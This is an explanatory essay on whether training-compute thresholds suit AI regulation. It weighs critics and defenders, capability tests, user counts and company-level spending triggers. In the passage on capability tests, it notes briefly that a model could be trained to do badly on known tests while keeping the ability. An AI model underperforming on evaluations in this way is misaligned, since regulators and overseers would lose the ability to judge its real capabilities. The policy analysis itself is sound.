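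Hooker approves of fixed limits for driving speed and blood alcohol, where the underlying facts barely change from year to year. For AI, she proposes examining the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for specific dangers. The EU's poverty line is also relative, set at 60% of median income.

The result would depend on which models are ranked. The top 5% to 10% would be 10 to 20 models out of 200, or 100 to 200 out of 2,000. A developer also couldn't know its rank until competitors had released their models. Hooker's proposal would keep the number of covered models manageable but would sacrifice the predictability that makes a rule attractive.

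### Lawyers who want a different bright line

In *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article for the online digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two corporate lawyers at the New York firm Cravath, argue that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and "chill innovation". They therefore accept the case for a fixed rule, but they argue that operations are an increasingly poor thing to count. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models despite training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

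They also warn that thresholds might lead developers to choose designs only because they need fewer operations, or to stop training just below a threshold and release a more error-prone model. The second risk seems small now. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that strict EU rules would cost at most $1.34 million for a $100 million model. Few companies would weaken a product that expensive to save so little, though some might do it to avoid scrutiny.

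Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to a use of compute that is hard to defend with the first-filter argument. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has prohibited certain investments in Chinese companies if they involve AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data. Above 10^23, investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals. The notification duty resembles a filter, but the prohibition makes a crude proxy decisive, which Heim and Koessler generally advise against. But an investor needs a clear answer before signing a contract, and few other standards could provide one.

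The article names other possible measures, including benchmarks, revenue and users, but doesn't recommend one.

US export controls in the 1990s show how a fixed threshold can become outdated. They defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards.

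Kumar and Manning forecast that more and more models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which regulators could address by raising the threshold. Hooker and the two Cravath lawyers are mainly worried that training compute is an outdated measure, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

Even changing the number can be slow. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations*. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs grow eightfold during an 18-month procedure. The Supreme Court made updating a threshold harder in 2024, when it ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts need no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still give an agency explicit power to update a threshold, but a power to adjust the number might not let the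 agency switch to another measure. The AI Act is more flexible, because it also allows the Commission to supplement "benchmarks and indicators".

### Objections from investors, policy groups and Princeton

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz attacked the thresholds as limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". On a podcast quoted by ABC News, he asked whether 10^26 might be "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". Biden's order would have required that model's developer to file reports but not to stop, so the objection would be stronger against a ban or a licence. Horowitz also complained that regulators imagine a few big companies jumping through "flaming hoops", a criticism that carries more weight as cheaper chips let smaller firms cross a fixed threshold.

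When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in 2024, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) to ask for thresholds based on performance. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, part of the same department, had just published draft guidance that assessed risk through capabilities. But that guidance was meant to help developers manage misuse, whereas companies had to be able to tell from the rule whether to report a model they might not have trained yet.

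The Center for Data Innovation also objected that open-source projects often have many informal contributors and no clear owner, which makes it hard to report who owns and possesses a model's weights. This is a real problem, but a performance threshold wouldn't solve it. The Center later urged Congress to have a federal standards body develop a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities, partly because legal definitions of frontier models may otherwise diverge.

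Other responses to the department's proposals accepted the use of compute. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reporting rule and asked Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have removed doubts about relying on a Korean War law. CSET's suggestion for a separate proposal on cloud companies combined a rule with a standard: a compute threshold would decide which models were "large", and the department would judge whether those models could help with cyberattacks.

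Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a deeper objection in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, with nothing in the request to distinguish them. The harm depends on who sends the email and to whom, so defences such as spam filters may do more good than restrictions on the model. If they are right, the objection applies to any threshold based on a model's properties, including its test scores. Their argument is most convincing for misuse that looks like ordinary use, and less convincing for a model that can find serious software flaws by itself, because that ability is a large part of the danger.

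Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, told ABC News that the compute measure had emerged in "good faith" but was already becoming obsolete. He wanted higher standards for models with a large effect on society, which may be small but have many users.

In the same article, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, defended the operation count as "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but accused some opponents of using this as an excuse to avoid any regulation. The accusation doesn't fit Hooker, who wants governments to scrutinise models already in use that the US threshold left out.

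### Whether lawyers and engineers are on opposite sides

A common account of this dispute, which gets some details right, is that lawyers wanted a fixed line and engineers resisted because they knew how messy the measurement was.

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, but engineers need a list of which operations to add up. The Commission's general answer is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Someone has to judge what contributed, so the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on a less precise standard.

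Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show how difficult that test could become. Suppose a model above a threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a second model below the threshold. Should any of the first model's compute count towards the second? The Commission's guidelines exclude compute used for exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. The guidelines were not written for research done by AI systems, and companies now use AI for a growing share of their research.

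Measurement error is another source of dispute. An engineer can report 9 × 10^24 FLOP give or take 30%, but regulators have to place the model on one side of 10^25. Traffic police in many countries handle a similar problem by subtracting a few kilometres an hour from a speed camera's reading before issuing a fine. The Commission allows for error in the provider's estimate but does not adjust the threshold, so a careful provider can still end up on the wrong side of it.

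Engineers and regulators also mean different things by a "model". An engineer can mean one particular set of weights, which changes with every training step, while a regulator needs something that lasts longer and that a company is responsible for. The Commission therefore had to write rules about lifecycles and modifications that no one would need just to train a model.

However, this story is wrong about who supports the thresholds. Heim, the most prominent defender, is an engineer, and Aguirre, another defender, is a physicist. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* also calls compute relatively easy to define, measure and verify, though it has reservations about relying on compute alone. The doubters include the two Cravath lawyers and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Hooker, the best-known sceptic among the engineers, proposes her own threshold.

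People divide more clearly over what the threshold is for. Those who want to use it to find models worth examining tend to accept it, while those who judge it as a measure of danger find it inadequate. Commercial interests may also play a part. Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, Cohere sells models that compete with those of larger companies, and Cravath advises technology clients. The other side isn't neutral either, since the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules.

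### Capability tests, user numbers and other measures

To replace compute as a filter, a measure should be something developers can work out before training, outsiders can check, and companies can't easily manipulate. Heim and Koessler rated eleven measures on these and other criteria. The table gives their ratings for five of them.

| Measure | Known before training | Outsiders can check it | Difficulty of gaming | Correlation with risk |
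|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | High | High | Medium |
| Capability tests | No | Medium | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | No | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | No | Medium | High | High for some risks, low for others |
| Risk estimates | Yes | Medium | Medium | High |

These are first-pass judgements from 2024 by two supporters of compute thresholds, and some look generous now. Compute is easier to game than they assumed, since a developer can leave a parent model's training out of a distilled model's total or let a model reason for longer after release. The table also omits their rating for ease of measurement, on which risk estimates do worst. Estimating the risk from a new technology relies heavily on expert guesswork, with little past data to correct it.

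Capability tests are the most popular alternative. They measure something closer to danger, and they don't go out of date just because training becomes more efficient. But nobody can run them before a model exists. It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the score. A company could also train a model to do badly on known tests without removing the underlying ability.

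Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would reward companies for not looking for them. Under a compute threshold, a developer gains nothing by skipping a test for biological weapons knowledge, because the result doesn't affect whether the law applies.

California nearly combined a fixed line with a performance test. The version of Senate Bill 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect it to match the performance of a 10^26 model "in 2024". This second test was meant to catch efficient models as algorithms improved. But no model was publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their plans with a model they had never seen. The legislature later replaced the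 performance test with the $100 million cost condition, which guarded against covering models that were cheap to train.

Keeping a capability test secret makes it harder to game but also harder to obey, as with the classified thresholds under Trump's June 2026 order. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, goes further and claims that the administration is regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers face an unpublished standard, and even a poorly chosen fixed line would give them more guidance.

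The number of users is a good guide to how many people a faulty model could harm, and companies often track it anyway. But it doesn't indicate the risk from a model that is used only inside a company or stolen before release. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining user numbers with compute, to cover the most widely used models as well as the largest.

*Legal Considerations* discusses the less familiar option of regulating models because they are poorly understood. US chemicals law does something like this. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and faces extra controls. An AI model could similarly leave the strictest class once regulators understood it. That would help with older models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which have no easy way out of that class under the AI Act. But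 every new model is unfamiliar at first, so regulators would still need a filter to choose which ones to study.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely less on rules for models and more on rules for the companies that develop them. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could count only compute spending instead.

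Their main reason is that many risks don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any threshold. They compare AI companies to banks, which US regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug individually.

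Spending works well as a filter because a company knows last year's total before it starts a new run, auditors can check the figure, and spending of a billion dollars is hard to hide. It also avoids most of the questions about synthetic data, merging and abandoned runs. Caputo observes that AI development was fairly transparent in the era of ever-larger pre-training runs, because governments could track the chips and energy. If developers now spread their compute over many kinds of work, a company's total spending remains visible even when no single run stands out.

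The sample law's definition is still open to argument because it covers research aimed at models with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is a standard rather than a fixed line. A large company could dispute which of its engineers work on such models, or divide the work between affiliates.

The larger weakness is that a company can build a powerful model for much less than $1 billion. At Clark's 2024 prices, including the allowance for failures, 10^26 operations cost $104 million in chip time. A company could pay for nine such runs and still be under the limit, before counting salaries and experiments. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their trigger would leave out smaller developers, but consider this an advantage because it spares start-ups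 and concentrates scarce government expertise on the biggest companies. Anyone more worried about a reckless small laboratory will see this exclusion as the main flaw.

The two approaches can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider using a model threshold to trigger duties for the whole company, and California's SB 53 already comes close to this by pairing an operation count for models with a revenue test for developers.

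A newer proposal would give rule-making to a self-regulatory organisation, a government-supervised industry body whose rules have the force of law. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is actively considering one for AI, and proposes that its rules bind all frontier developers. Someone would still have to define a frontier developer, and the options would still be a number of operations, a sum of money or an official's judgement.
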